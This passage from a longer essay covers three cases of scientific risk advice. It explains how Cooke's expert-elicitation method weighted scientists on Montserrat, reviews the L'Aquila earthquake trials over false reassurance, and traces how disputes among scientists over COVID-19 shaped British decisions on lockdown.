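The panel and the committee obtained many of their probabilities through structured expert elicitation, which collects experts' judgements separately, tests the experts on questions with known answers and combines their judgements according to the results. Aspinall and Gordon Woo had proposed it for volcanic crises shortly before the eruption, with the quarrel in Guadeloupe in mind. They chose the "classical model" developed by Roger Cooke at Delft University of Technology. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) explains the method and reports its first use in a volcanic emergency, on Montserrat.

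A facilitator writes the questions and states the background conditions so that all the experts answer the same question. Each expert answers alone. For an unknown quantity, the expert gives three figures, judging that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. The first and third figures mark the ends of the expert's 90% range.

The experts do the same for test questions, whose true answers the facilitator knows or will soon learn. On Montserrat, these included what percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide pyroclastic flows had caused and how much a well-known evacuation had cost.

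**Calibration score.** The three figures divide the possible values into four bands. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into these bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 questions, that means about 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers. If *p* stands for these expected shares and *s* for the shares actually observed, the gap between them is

*D* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

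*D* is zero when the shares match exactly, but even a perfectly calibrated expert will usually show some gap by chance. With *N* questions, chance alone makes 2*ND* roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (the number of bands minus one). The calibration score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

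**Informativeness.** An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, which would be useless to an official, so the method also rewards narrow ranges. It compares each expert's answer with a flat distribution, which spreads probability evenly over the plausible values. The formula has the same form as the one for *D*, but *s* is now the probability the expert gives to each band and *p* is the proportion of the scale the band covers. Aspinall's chapter uses the letter *I* for both quantities, which makes the formulas easy to misread. The expert's score is the average over the questions, and an expert whose answers are no more informative than the flat distribution scores zero.

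An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the informativeness score. The analyst can also give no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off. As with the Brier score, experts cannot expect to gain in the long run by misreporting their beliefs.

The table compares two invented experts who answer 20 test questions. One is overconfident, and half of the true answers lie outside his 90% ranges. The other is more cautious, though not perfect. For simplicity, every answer is on a scale from 0 to 100, and both experts always give 50 as their middle figure. The overconfident expert's range always runs from 30 to 70, and the cautious expert's from 20 to 80.

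| | Overconfident expert | Cautious expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bands | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2, 8, 8, 2 |
| True answers outside the 90% range | 10 | 4 |
| *D* | 0.51 | 0.044 |
| 2*ND* | 20.4 | 1.8 |
| Calibration score | 0.00014 | 0.62 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Weight | 0.00008 | 0.14 |

The overconfident expert's narrow ranges give him more than twice the cautious expert's informativeness score, but his calibration score is about 4,500 times lower. As a result, the cautious expert gets about 1,800 times as much weight.

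The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions. If the overconfident expert puts the chance of a dome collapse at 90% and the cautious expert puts it at 20%, a simple average would be 55%, but the weighted average is about 20% because the overconfident expert has almost no weight.

A disaster usually requires several things to happen in turn, so the experts estimate the chance of each step separately and show every possible path as a branch of an event tree. For example, they might put the chance that the dome keeps growing at 80%, the chance that a growing dome then collapses at 50%, and the chance that the collapse sends a flow towards a village at 10%. Multiplying these gives a 4% chance of a flow towards the village. The Montserrat team updated its first event tree twice within about a year.

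### The weights and the test questions

More than 70 scientists and technical staff took the test on Montserrat. Before any adjustment, the heaviest weight was 48,000 times the lightest. Such unequal weights would have left most of the team with almost no influence, and Aspinall reports that the people who commission these exercises often find this hard to accept. The analyst can reduce the test's "power", which means scoring the experts as if they had answered fewer questions. The ratio fell to 174 to 1 at half power and to 27 to 1 at a third.

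This adjustment can change the advice. In the invented example, cutting the power to a third would reduce the cautious expert's advantage from about 1,800:1 to about 5:1 and raise the pooled chance of a collapse from 20% to 32%. The adjustment is the analyst's judgement, but unlike a committee chairman's judgement, it is on record and other people can redo the calculation.

The test questions are a more serious weakness. The team wrote only a few, hastily, in the first weeks of the crisis. Aspinall says they tested how well people reasoned about volcanic hazards rather than their scientific knowledge. But someone who can judge how uncertain to be about the cost of a past evacuation may not be able to do the same for how the dome will behave next month. Aspinall concedes that such tests are harder to justify in volcanology than in a more precisely defined field such as meteorology.

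Aspinall and Wadge offer a better test by comparing 110 of the committee's probabilities with what happened. They used the Brier skill score, which is positive when a forecast has a smaller squared error than a baseline. Of the 75 forecasts that concerned threats to life, 83% beat the baseline. Aspinall and Wadge also write that no hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded the scenarios they had considered. Most advisers in emergencies cannot show a record nearly this good, and few have kept one at all. But the baseline was only an "uninformed" forecast. If that means 50% for a yes-or-no question, it is easy to beat when the events are rare. An expert who gives 20% to something that does not happen has a squared error of 0.04, against 0.25 for the baseline. The comparison also doesn't show whether weighting the experts helped, so a simple average of their forecasts might have done as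 well.

### What the procedure did to the disagreement

Aspinall writes that the scientists still held a wide range of opinions even though Montserrat's volcano became one of the most closely monitored in the world. Elicitation let them express those differences without going to the press. Experts gave their figures semi-confidentially, so they did not have to defend them in front of politicians, journalists or senior colleagues. Local technicians, whom a traditional hierarchy would probably have ignored, took the same test and had a say. The advice came from the group, which made it harder for one confident individual to dominate, as Brousse and Tazieff had each done at different times in Guadeloupe.

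Aspinall brought the method to the island, so he is not a neutral judge of it. He says that the volcanologists involved welcomed it, but that some others were reluctant because subjective probability was unfamiliar to them. *Modelling risk and risking models* (Donovan and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that neither the scientists nor the public universally accepted it, though many saw that it was necessary. The method has since spread to French volcanology. *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* (Tadini, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reports an exercise for Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on the French island of La Réunion. Its co-authors include Komorowski, who had worked on the reanalysis of the Guadeloupe crisis.

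A single pooled figure can also hide disagreement from the people who have to act on it. If half the team says 5% and the other half says 95%, the average is 50%, the same as if everyone had said 50%. The method produces a range that would reveal the difference, but the team usually left the ranges off the event trees it showed the public because, Aspinall explained, they made the picture too complicated to help general understanding. That may be true of a chart with a dozen branches, but a reader who sees only "10%" cannot tell whether the scientists meant 9% to 11% or 1% to 40%, and may feel misled if the figure later changes a lot. The advisory committee was more open. It published a short summary and a full technical report after its assessments, and its graphs of the risk to the population included estimates of the uncertainty.

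### What officials did with the figures

According to Aspinall and Wadge, the authorities' decisions were mostly consistent with the committee's risk estimates, but few if any could be traced to specific advice from it. The authorities did not formally explain their decisions to the committee and relied on the observatory for daily guidance. Nobody had settled what level of risk was tolerable, so officials had no threshold to compare the probabilities with.

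A case from 2007 suggests that the advice sometimes mattered more than this implies. Donovan and Oppenheimer interviewed 21 scientists, 31 residents and 10 officials in 2008 and 2009 and attended two of the committee's meetings. On 8 January 2007 a dome collapse sent pyroclastic flows down the Belham Valley, towards inhabited areas. In February the committee warned that the existing boundary of the evacuation zone had no "margin of safety", and the local disaster committee then evacuated another area. Over those weeks the scientists used four computer models, including new ones for sideways blasts. Part of the rise in the estimated risk came from the better models rather than from any change in the volcano, which is a legitimate reason to revise a forecast but is hard to explain to people who have just had to leave their homes.

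A British official valued the committee for its "hard numbers" and its long view. A local official was less impressed, because the scientists had once given a high probability to a sideways blast that never happened, and repeated what some people said about models, that "you only get out of your computer what you put in". This official clearly held the forecast against the scientists, so stating a forecast as a probability only partly protects an adviser's credibility.

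The quarrels that remained were mostly about how much risk to accept. Scientists and officials described the British government as cautious, because it did not want to be responsible for deaths, and the local government as keener to keep the island functioning. Allègre had argued in 1976 that scientists should supply the facts and leave evacuations to the authorities. Montserrat adopted roughly this division of labour, but scientists on the island were still often blamed for evacuations that officials had ordered. One senior scientist complained that the authorities could "hide behind" the observatory.

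### Who trusted the scientists

The best evidence about trust comes from Haynes, Barclay and Pidgeon (2007), *The issue of trust and its influence on risk communication*. Their fieldwork began in January 2003, a difficult time for the scientists. The previous October, as the dome grew towards the Belham Valley, the authorities had given about 300 families 48 hours to leave. The families stayed away for ten months, and some took legal action against the governor. In July 2003 the dome collapsed away from the valley, in the largest dome collapse recorded on Montserrat. The families' homes were unharmed, so many could regard the evacuation as a false alarm.

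The researchers interviewed 35 members of the public and 31 people involved in managing the crisis: 13 scientists, nine government officials, four people from the civil authorities, two development staff and three journalists. They also sat in on meetings. In early 2004 they gave questionnaires to 215 residents and got 173 back. Respondents rated how much they trusted various sources to tell the truth about the volcano, from 1 ("distrust a lot") to 5 ("trust a lot").

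| Source | Trust a little or a lot | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and family | 77% | 4.24 |
| Scientists | 74% | 3.94 |
| Local radio station | 69% | 3.91 |
| Emergency Operations Centre | 69% | 3.77 |
| British Governor's Office | 46% | 3.15 |
| Montserratian Government | 41% | 3.03 |
| World press | 30% | 2.59 |

Officials did not fill in the questionnaire, so the evidence on their views comes only from the interviews and meetings. Most officials trusted the scientists highly, especially the British officials and those who had to carry out decisions. A senior police representative compared the relationship to that between a doctor and a patient. A Montserratian minister said that over time he had seen all the predictions come true.

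Two local ministers and a former minister had doubts. They were troubled that the scientists could not reduce the uncertainty, thought the scientists had different ideas about acceptable risk, and suspected them of being too close to the British government, which employed some of them. One minister said that, convinced or not, "I have to act on their advice". A politician who ignored a warning would be liable for any deaths. The fact that officials followed the advice therefore does not prove they believed it.

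The public's trust also had limits. Respondents gave the scientists 4.27 out of 5 for competence but only 2.48 for integrity, which the questionnaire measured with a question about whether the British government had too much influence on them. The governor's office and the local government scored no higher on that question. About 65% agreed that the observatory and the governor's office exaggerated the danger, so more than a third of the sample must have both trusted the scientists and thought they exaggerated.

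Colonial rule explains some of this suspicion. The British Geological Survey had taken control of the observatory early in the crisis, and several islanders told the researchers that they would have felt more comfortable with more Caribbean scientists, who would understand what people stood to lose. Elicitation could not remove this kind of distrust, because it improves how scientists combine their estimates but does not change who appoints them. The islanders also had reason to be wary of London's judgement, which had been wrong about the crater in 1935.

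Discretion did not prevent all public disagreement. A resident with a background in biology used much the same figures as the scientists to argue that the lower Belham Valley was not in danger, and some of the evacuees believed him. One islander said that the scientists did not answer him, and that "if you don't hear the dispute he's talking the truth". Almost half the respondents agreed that it was sometimes hard to know whom to believe because there were different views about the volcano.

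Haynes and colleagues think their findings support the guidelines that ask volcanologists to present a united front. But no rival group of volcanologists was active on Montserrat at the time, as they point out, so they could not compare united scientists with divided ones. They call for a study of a place where rival groups have come into conflict.

As a rough comparison, De Vanssay's survey of evacuees on Guadeloupe also found that 74% trusted scientists. There, 13% distrusted them, compared with 17% on Montserrat. The surveys were 26 years apart and asked different questions of people who had been through different crises, so the matching figures are partly a coincidence. Still, they give no sign that the quarrel left the public much less trusting.

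The officials differed more. The French government turned to an international committee to settle the scientists' dispute, while the British government kept the same method and much the same kind of panel for 17 years. The absence of a public quarrel may help explain this, but the eruption had also shown that the danger was real, and Britain appointed the panel itself.

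## What did the L'Aquila earthquake trial punish?

On Montserrat in 1996, the public learned the scientists' view from a politician, who reduced it to the word "minimal". In the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, after months of small earthquakes, a government official likewise told residents that there was no danger and that the scientific community agreed. Less than a week later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

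In 2012 an Italian judge convicted six scientists and the official because they had assessed the risk badly and led some of the victims to believe they were safe at home. The judge accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but many people believe the scientists were convicted for failing to predict it. Mackinnon (2014), for instance, reported on scientists who "faced jail for failing to predict" it. Higher courts later acquitted the scientists, so only the official's conviction, for false reassurance, still stands.

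### Tremors, radon and a phone call

An earthquake swarm is a long run of small earthquakes, none much bigger than the rest. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019), in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, date the start of L'Aquila's swarm to October 2008 and count more than 100 tremors in March 2009 alone. Buildings cracked and schools often closed. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, alarmed people further by predicting a strong earthquake. He based his predictions on measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, but seismologists do not accept this method. The earthquake that came is weak evidence for it because Giuliani made several predictions, and a fair test would also have to include his false alarms and the earthquakes he missed.

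On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, who headed the national Civil Protection Department, phoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible for the office, and told her that her staff must never write such things. Yet in the same call, he said he was sending the Major Risks Commission, the government's scientific advisers on disasters, to L'Aquila as "more of a media move". He wanted to silence the alarmists, and he already knew the scientists would say that 100 tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence because they released energy, so the big earthquake would never come.

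Most seismologists reject the idea that small tremors make a big one less likely, partly because small tremors release so little energy. An earthquake's energy is proportional to 10^(1.5 × magnitude), so a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 10^(1.5 × 2.3), or 2,800, times as much energy as one of magnitude 4. Bertolaso's 100 tremors would have released less than 4% of the energy of the earthquake that came a week later.

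### "No danger"

A few minutes before the commission met at 18:30 on 31 March, Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, gave a television interview outside the building (transcript in Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012). He said that the scientists would shortly assess the swarm, but he called it normal for the region and asked people to stay alert without being anxious. He then said that there was no danger, and that the scientific community kept telling him the situation was favourable because of the continuous discharge of energy. When the reporter suggested a good glass of wine in the meantime, De Bernardinis recommended a Montepulciano.

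According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, the station broadcast the interview after the meeting. Viewers therefore had good reason to take it for the commission's conclusion.

The meeting lasted an hour. The six scientists were three seismologists, two earthquake engineers and the volcanologist Franco Barberi, the commission's deputy president. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. According to the minutes, they thought a shock like the 1703 earthquake was unlikely in the short term, although they could not completely rule it out. They also saw no reason to treat a series of small shocks as a sign that a big one was coming. Barberi said that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was to strengthen buildings. Nobody asked the regional officials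 whether L'Aquila had an emergency plan. Stati closed the meeting by thanking the scientists for statements that would let her reassure the public.

The participants did not sign the formal minutes until the afternoon of 6 April, hours after the earthquake. But a Civil Protection employee had typed a draft on 1 April, and witnesses confirmed that the two versions match. The draft includes the phrase about the discharge of energy. Stati testified that one of the experts had said it, though she could not remember which, and that nobody had objected.

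In a television interview after the meeting, Barberi said that swarms very rarely lead to anything worse but that he could not rule out a stronger shock. This was close to a graded claim, although he gave no figure. Massimo Cialente, the mayor, told viewers there should be "absolutely" no risk to buildings' structure. He later testified that he was repeating a remark by Gian Michele Calvi, one of the engineers, that only non-structural parts such as ceilings were likely to be damaged.

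One seismologist at the meeting disagreed: Christian Del Pinto, of the civil protection service in the neighbouring region of Molise, who had come only to listen. He phoned his superior and pointed out that a week earlier, when the strongest shock had been magnitude 2.8, the commission could have said with equal confidence that nothing stronger would come. Then a magnitude 4 struck the day before the meeting, and he asked what would happen if a 5 struck the next week. Both men described this call after the earthquake had proved him right, so hindsight may have made his warning clearer in their memories. Still, his argument was sound on the evidence available that evening, and residents never heard it.

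Two more shocks woke or worried people on the night of 5 April, one in the evening and one just after midnight. The main earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. It injured about 1,500 people and displaced about 100,000, according to L'Indipendente (2024), an Italian news site.

### What the trial judge punished

Prosecutors charged the six scientists and De Bernardinis with manslaughter. They named 37 of the 309 dead and five of the injured, and argued that the commission had led these people to stay at home. The trial began in September 2011, and on 22 October 2012 Judge Marco Billi sentenced all seven to six years in prison.

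Scotti explains Billi's reasoning in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*. A 1992 law gave the commission the tasks of "prediction" and "prevention", and defined prediction as studying the causes of disasters and identifying the risks. Billi held that the scientists could not have foreseen the earthquake but could have assessed the risk, because such an earthquake was consistent with L'Aquila's history and the official 2004 hazard map, and many buildings were weak. He also found that the defendants had contradicted themselves. If nobody can predict an earthquake, nobody can rule one out, yet they had left people certain that the swarm would end harmlessly.

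Billi then had to show that this had caused deaths. For each victim, he asked how the person had reacted to earlier earthquakes, whether they had heard the commission's conclusions and whether they then behaved differently. He excluded some deaths, including that of an elderly woman who was too frail to spend a night outdoors and slept near the door instead. Her roof fell too quickly for her to get out, so better advice would not have saved her. By the time of the appeal, 29 deaths remained in the case.

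He thought the defendants were especially guilty because they had taken a "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation, in words quoted by Physics World. This was the most serious accusation against the scientists because it meant they had used their credibility to support officials instead of giving them their own judgement.

The verdict shocked scientists abroad. A *Nature* editorial, quoted by Motherboard, called it "perverse" and warned that it would discourage scientists from advising the public on risk. Many critics misunderstood the charge, but the fear was reasonable, because a scientist who reads that six colleagues were sentenced to prison after an hour's meeting may well refuse to advise. The law was also vague. In May 2012, during the trial, Italy rewrote the law's definition of prediction, and Scotti thinks Billi would probably not have convicted anyone of manslaughter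 under the new wording.

### Why the appeal judges cleared the scientists

Three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists on 10 November 2014. They reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years and upheld his conviction for 13 of the 29 deaths. Imperiale and Vanclay compare the two judgments, which differed on nearly every important point.

| Issue | Trial, 2012 | Appeal, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting | An official meeting, which the scientists knew had a public purpose | An irregular meeting without a quorum, to give the Civil Protection Department advice |
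| The standard for the scientists | Their legal duty to predict and prevent disasters | The science of the time |
| Weak buildings | The scientists should have assessed them | Irrelevant to the purpose of the meeting |
| What the public heard | The scientists should have corrected misleading statements | The Civil Protection Department alone was responsible |

The appeal judges found no proof that the six scientists knew officials would make a public statement. That is hard to accept for two of them. Barberi took part in the press conference, and the trial established that he and Mauro Dolce, who ran the department's seismic risk office, each phoned Bertolaso that night to report that the meeting had gone "as instructed". The other four may have known less.

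The judges' account of the science can also be disputed. They held that there had been no reason to think the swarm made a large earthquake more likely, and that scientists had taken this idea seriously only since L'Aquila. In *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015), the seismologist Francesco Mulargia, then a member of the commission, calls it "scientifically false" to say that a cluster of earthquakes leaves the probability unchanged. He says that about 99 swarms in 100 do not lead to a major earthquake, but that swarms are still an important warning sign. Del Pinto's phone call also suggests that some seismologists took the idea seriously before the earthquake.

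The case ended in the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, on 20 November 2015. *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that Romolo Como, the prosecutor from the appeal, demanded to know why none of the experts had told the officials in the room that the idea of a discharge of energy was nonsense. Giuseppina Fodaroni, the prosecutor at the Court of Cassation, replied that the experts' message, that the chance of a major earthquake had neither risen nor fallen, was neutral and not reassuring. She thought it should have made De Bernardinis more careful about what he said after the meeting. The court agreed with her, clearing the six scientists and upholding De Bernardinis's conviction. In its view, the commission's members owed the government their best scientific advice, while the civil protection authorities were responsible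 for protecting and informing the public.

### Did the reassurance keep people indoors?

Both the trial and appeal judges accepted that official reassurance had led to some people's deaths. The best evidence was that people had changed their habits. Many residents used to spend the night outside after a strong shock. Survivors from a student residence testified that they had fled every shock before the reassurances, according to the regional newspaper Il Centro. Comparing a person's behaviour before and after 31 March is more convincing than asking them whom they trusted, and it accounts for some people being more cautious than others.

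The evidence linking the meeting to the victims' decisions leaves other explanations open. People who have been through months of harmless tremors may stop running outside whatever officials tell them. The defence lawyers argued that nobody had proved the link. For most of the dead, the evidence came from relatives, many of whom were seeking damages and had spent two and a half years thinking about that night. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, notes that the trial judge established the link using a theory of how shared ideas shape people's perception of danger, while the appeal judges relied on common experience.

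Habituation probably does not explain everything, because some people changed their behaviour within a few days, when months of tremors had not changed it. The reassurance therefore probably persuaded some residents to stay indoors, but how many is much less certain. The judges examined 37 deaths, attributed first 29 and then 13 of them to the reassurance, and never tried to estimate the effect on the whole city.

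Civil courts have been more sceptical. In an October 2022 ruling on a block of flats in Via Campo di Fossa, a judge put 30% of the blame on the people who died there, because they had gone to sleep despite the two shocks that night, and reduced the compensation accordingly (L'Indipendente, 2022). Nine of the victims prosecutors named in the manslaughter trial died in that building. The city then asked the families of 27 victims to pay its legal costs, according to L'Indipendente's *L'Aquila, il Comune chiede i soldi indietro ai familiari di 27 vittime* (2023).

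In 2024 L'Aquila's appeal court refused compensation to the families of seven students. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports that the judges blamed the students' "incautious conduct" and found no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced them. The families also had to pay nearly €14,000 in costs, and the newspaper expected them to appeal to the Court of Cassation. Blitz Quotidiano reported that in 2015 the head of the Civil Protection Department had demanded that some of the families return, with interest, damages they had received after the first trial.

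These rulings do not strictly contradict the conviction of De Bernardinis, because each depends on what particular people knew and did. But they are harsh on the families, because an official told residents on television not to worry and a court later found some of those residents at fault for not being cautious enough.

### The scientists' defence and the families' case

Giulio Selvaggi, the former director of the National Earthquake Centre, told the appeal court that he had shown the meeting a map with L'Aquila in the highest hazard category, and that he would say the same again. The scientists' lawyers added that their clients' opinions were correct and that their clients were not responsible for the words of De Bernardinis, who had given the most reassuring interview before the meeting began.

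The families believed the scientists had let officials use their names to calm the city and had said nothing when they heard an idea they knew to be wrong. They did not claim that the scientists should have known the date of the earthquake. Maurizio Cora, who lost his wife and two daughters, said: "If they had said there was a risk they would have done their job".

The scientists have the better case on criminal guilt, because imprisoning advisers for a colleague's interview, or for failing to meet a standard the law had not defined, would be dangerous. But the families are right about professional duty. A hazard map shows how dangerous a region is over decades. L'Aquila's residents already knew theirs was dangerous and wanted to know whether to sleep indoors that week. After officials announced that everybody could relax, Barberi or Enzo Boschi, the president of the national seismology institute,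 might have corrected them with one sentence: "We did not say that, and a strong earthquake is still possible."

### How L'Aquila differed from Guadeloupe

In Guadeloupe, scientists of similar standing disagreed publicly, and the authorities sided with the one who predicted catastrophe. In L'Aquila, no prominent scientist publicly contradicted another. A technician whom seismologists did not take seriously made a categorical prediction, and an official responded with a categorical reassurance in the scientists' name. The scientists did not correct it, and the only expert known to have objected at the time did so by phone.

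Officials could reject Giuliani's method without saying that L'Aquila was safe. He could not know that an earthquake was coming, but that did not mean none was coming. Officials who want to stop a panic can easily go from saying the first to saying the second. Barberi kept the two claims separate in his interview, but De Bernardinis did not.

The errors also did different kinds of harm. In Guadeloupe, a false alarm disrupted the lives of tens of thousands of people for months, while in L'Aquila false reassurance may have led to some deaths. Guadeloupe's evacuees could still trust Tazieff after Brousse's prediction failed, but the people of L'Aquila had no rival expert to turn to except Giuliani, whose reputation could only benefit from the commission's failure. Outside the court after the 2014 appeal, citizens who saw the scientists as part of the state shouted "shame" and said that the state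 had acquitted itself.

### Short-term probabilities

Soon after the earthquake, the Italian government set up an international commission on earthquake forecasting, led by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan. The commission found no reliable way to predict individual earthquakes, from radon or anything else. It recommended that governments instead publish regularly updated probabilities, which is called operational earthquake forecasting. Small earthquakes cluster in time and space and occasionally precede larger ones, so the probability from a statistical model can rise during a swarm and fall as the swarm dies down. Italy's seismology institute later built such a system for the Civil Protection Department.

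Models that seismologists later applied to L'Aquila suggested that the swarm had raised the chance of a large earthquake to many times its normal level, but that the chance on any one day was still well below 1%. If a swarm has a 1% chance of leading to a major earthquake, which is Mulargia's figure, and that whole chance falls within a single week, the daily probability is roughly 0.14%, or 1 in 700.

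Under the cost-loss rule, this risk would hardly justify evacuating a city, but a night in the car is a small burden for a family. Whether sleeping outside was worthwhile depended on the building. Of the roughly 100,000 people the earthquake displaced, about 0.3% died, so the average resident's chance of dying on a given night was less than 1 in 200,000. For someone in a weak building with, say, a 10% chance of killing its occupants in a strong earthquake, the risk was about 1 in 7,000 each night. That one-night risk was not much lower than the risk over a whole year in the second most dangerous inhabited area of Montserrat in 1997. People in cracked or badly built houses therefore had good reason to keep sleeping outside, and the commission could have told them so without predicting an earthquake.

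Such a warning would usually look unnecessary afterwards. If Mulargia is right, 99 of every 100 swarms end without a major earthquake, and an agency that announced "an earthquake is coming" each time would soon have Giuliani's reputation for false alarms. A forecast of a 1% chance avoids that problem, but it can protect seismologists' credibility only if the public hears the figure. If only officials receive the forecast, they can tell the public there is "no danger".

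## How did scientists' disputes over COVID-19 affect the governments they advised?

Unlike the scientists in L'Aquila, who let officials speak for them, scientists during the COVID-19 pandemic spoke for themselves and contradicted one another in public for two years, over lockdowns, masks and how the virus spread. The authorities they advised reacted differently to each dispute. Boris Johnson, Britain's prime minister, heard both sides on lockdown and kept postponing a decision he already disliked. The World Health Organization (WHO) began to correct a mistake within days of a public protest by scientists. Swedish ministers stood by their public health agency, and a national commission later criticised them for relying on it too much.

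### Imperial and Oxford, March 2020

British ministers got most of their scientific advice through SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. Its members debated in private, and its chairs, the chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance and the chief medical officer Chris Whitty, then signed off minutes that gave ministers a single view. On 13 March 2020 SAGE agreed unanimously that completely suppressing the virus would cause a second peak. This categorical claim made an early lockdown look self-defeating.

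On 10 March 2020, Neil Ferguson, an epidemic modeller at Imperial College London who sat on SAGE, emailed a paper on the timing of restrictions to an adviser in Downing Street. Counsel at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) said that Ferguson was extremely keen for Boris Johnson to see it. Ferguson evidently doubted that his views were reaching Johnson through the usual channel.

On 16 March Ferguson's team published an estimate that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop the virus. They assumed that each case would infect 2.4 others at first, so that 81% of people would eventually catch the virus, and that 0.9% of those infected would die. In a population of 65 million, that gives about 470,000 deaths, close to the result of the full simulation. They estimated that isolating the sick and shielding older people would only halve the deaths, and recommended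 suppressing the virus until a vaccine arrived. Many people mistook the 510,000 for a forecast, though it assumed that nobody would take precautions.

On 24 March the *Financial Times* reported on a rival model from Oxford, under a headline suggesting that half the population might already have caught the virus. The team, which included the epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta, had fitted its model to the early deaths, but deaths alone cannot show how many people have been infected. Five hundred deaths would fit 50,000 infections if 1% of infected people die, or five million if 0.01% do. The researchers therefore presented several possibilities and called for antibody surveys to choose between them.

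Gupta was less careful in May, when she told the website UnHerd that the epidemic was on its way out and that the virus probably killed no more than 1 in 1,000 of those it infected. That summer, surveys found antibodies in only about 6% of adults in England, which implied a death rate of about 9 in 1,000. Imperial had been right about how deadly the virus was, though Oxford had been right to call for antibody surveys to measure it.

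Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on the day Imperial published its report. He ordered the first lockdown on 23 March, the day before the Oxford story appeared, so the Oxford model cannot have delayed it. Imperial's report probably hastened the lockdown, although some of Johnson's aides had concluded the weekend before the report that the existing plan would overwhelm the hospitals.

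The delay was partly due to advice on which the official scientists agreed. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second report of the public inquiry she chairs, quotes John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. He said that the official modellers were slow to study lockdowns in detail because he was not sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. Another member of the modelling group, Leon Danon, complained that Imperial and Edmunds's school dominated it and that this made the advice less robust. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, said in his reply to the report, quoted by BBC News, that experts had been "completely wrong" on most of the big questions in early 2020 and had advised against serious restrictions. Cummings was defending his own record, but the SAGE minutes of 13 March give his account some support.

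Hallett's report attributed about 23,000 avoidable deaths by 1 July 2020 to the delay, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* (2025). Imperial researchers, including Ferguson, published a matching figure in 2021 for a lockdown one week earlier, so the estimate depends on the assumptions of one side in the dispute. However, the main conclusion, that a week mattered a great deal when infections were doubling every few days, requires little modelling.

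In May 2020 David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up Independent SAGE, which streamed its meetings to the public. The official SAGE had kept its membership secret, and newspapers had just revealed that Cummings attended its meetings. The government published the names of most participants on the day the rival group first met, though journalists and MPs had also been demanding them. Independent SAGE had less effect on policy. It warned that 1 June was too early to reopen schools in England, but the government began reopening them that day. It later called for Britain to eliminate the virus, which the UK government never attempted.

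### The prime minister hears both sides

By September infections were rising again, and Johnson had limited social gatherings to six people, the "Rule of 6". On 20 September he held a video call on whether the government should intervene further. Edmunds and Angela McLean, the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, argued for stronger measures. Gupta and Carl Heneghan, who directed Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, represented the opposing view. Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, described his country's approach.

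In her briefing note, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released in *COVID-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (2023), Gupta admitted that nobody could measure how close Britain was to herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for infections to stop growing. Yet of the two policies she set out, she favoured one that depended on reaching herd immunity, by protecting vulnerable people while those at low risk caught the virus and became immune. Tegnell gave opponents of restrictions only partial support. He thought most non-medical measures had comparatively little effect, but he said the government should intervene and called it a myth that Sweden had done nothing.

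The next day Gupta and Heneghan emailed the Cabinet Office to complain that the format had given them no chance to reply to Edmunds and McLean, whose data, they said, were "offered up with conviction" but did not survive scrutiny. Their first example was a graph from May on which countries that locked down earlier had done better. Since then Peru, with its strict lockdown, had reached 948 deaths per million and Chile 641, both above Britain's 615. This was a fair criticism of the graph and evidence that a strict lockdown could fail, but it was not evidence that Britain could safely wait.

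Their second example was also correct. McLean had cited communities where 70% of people had antibodies as evidence that herd immunity required a very high level of infection. But an epidemic does not stop when it reaches the herd immunity threshold. It begins to shrink there, and infects many more people on the way down. If each case infects *R* others at the start and everybody is equally likely to catch the virus, the threshold is 1 − 1/*R*, but the share *z* who are eventually infected satisfies

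*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

If an epidemic ends up infecting 70% of people, *R* is about 1.7 and the herd immunity threshold is only about 42%. McLean's evidence therefore did not prove what she thought it did. But surveys had found antibodies in only about 6% of adults in England, and even though antibodies fade, Britain was far below 42%. Gupta was right on the technical point, but that did not make her policy any safer. By the end of March 2021, Britain's recorded deaths had risen from 615 per million to about 1,900.

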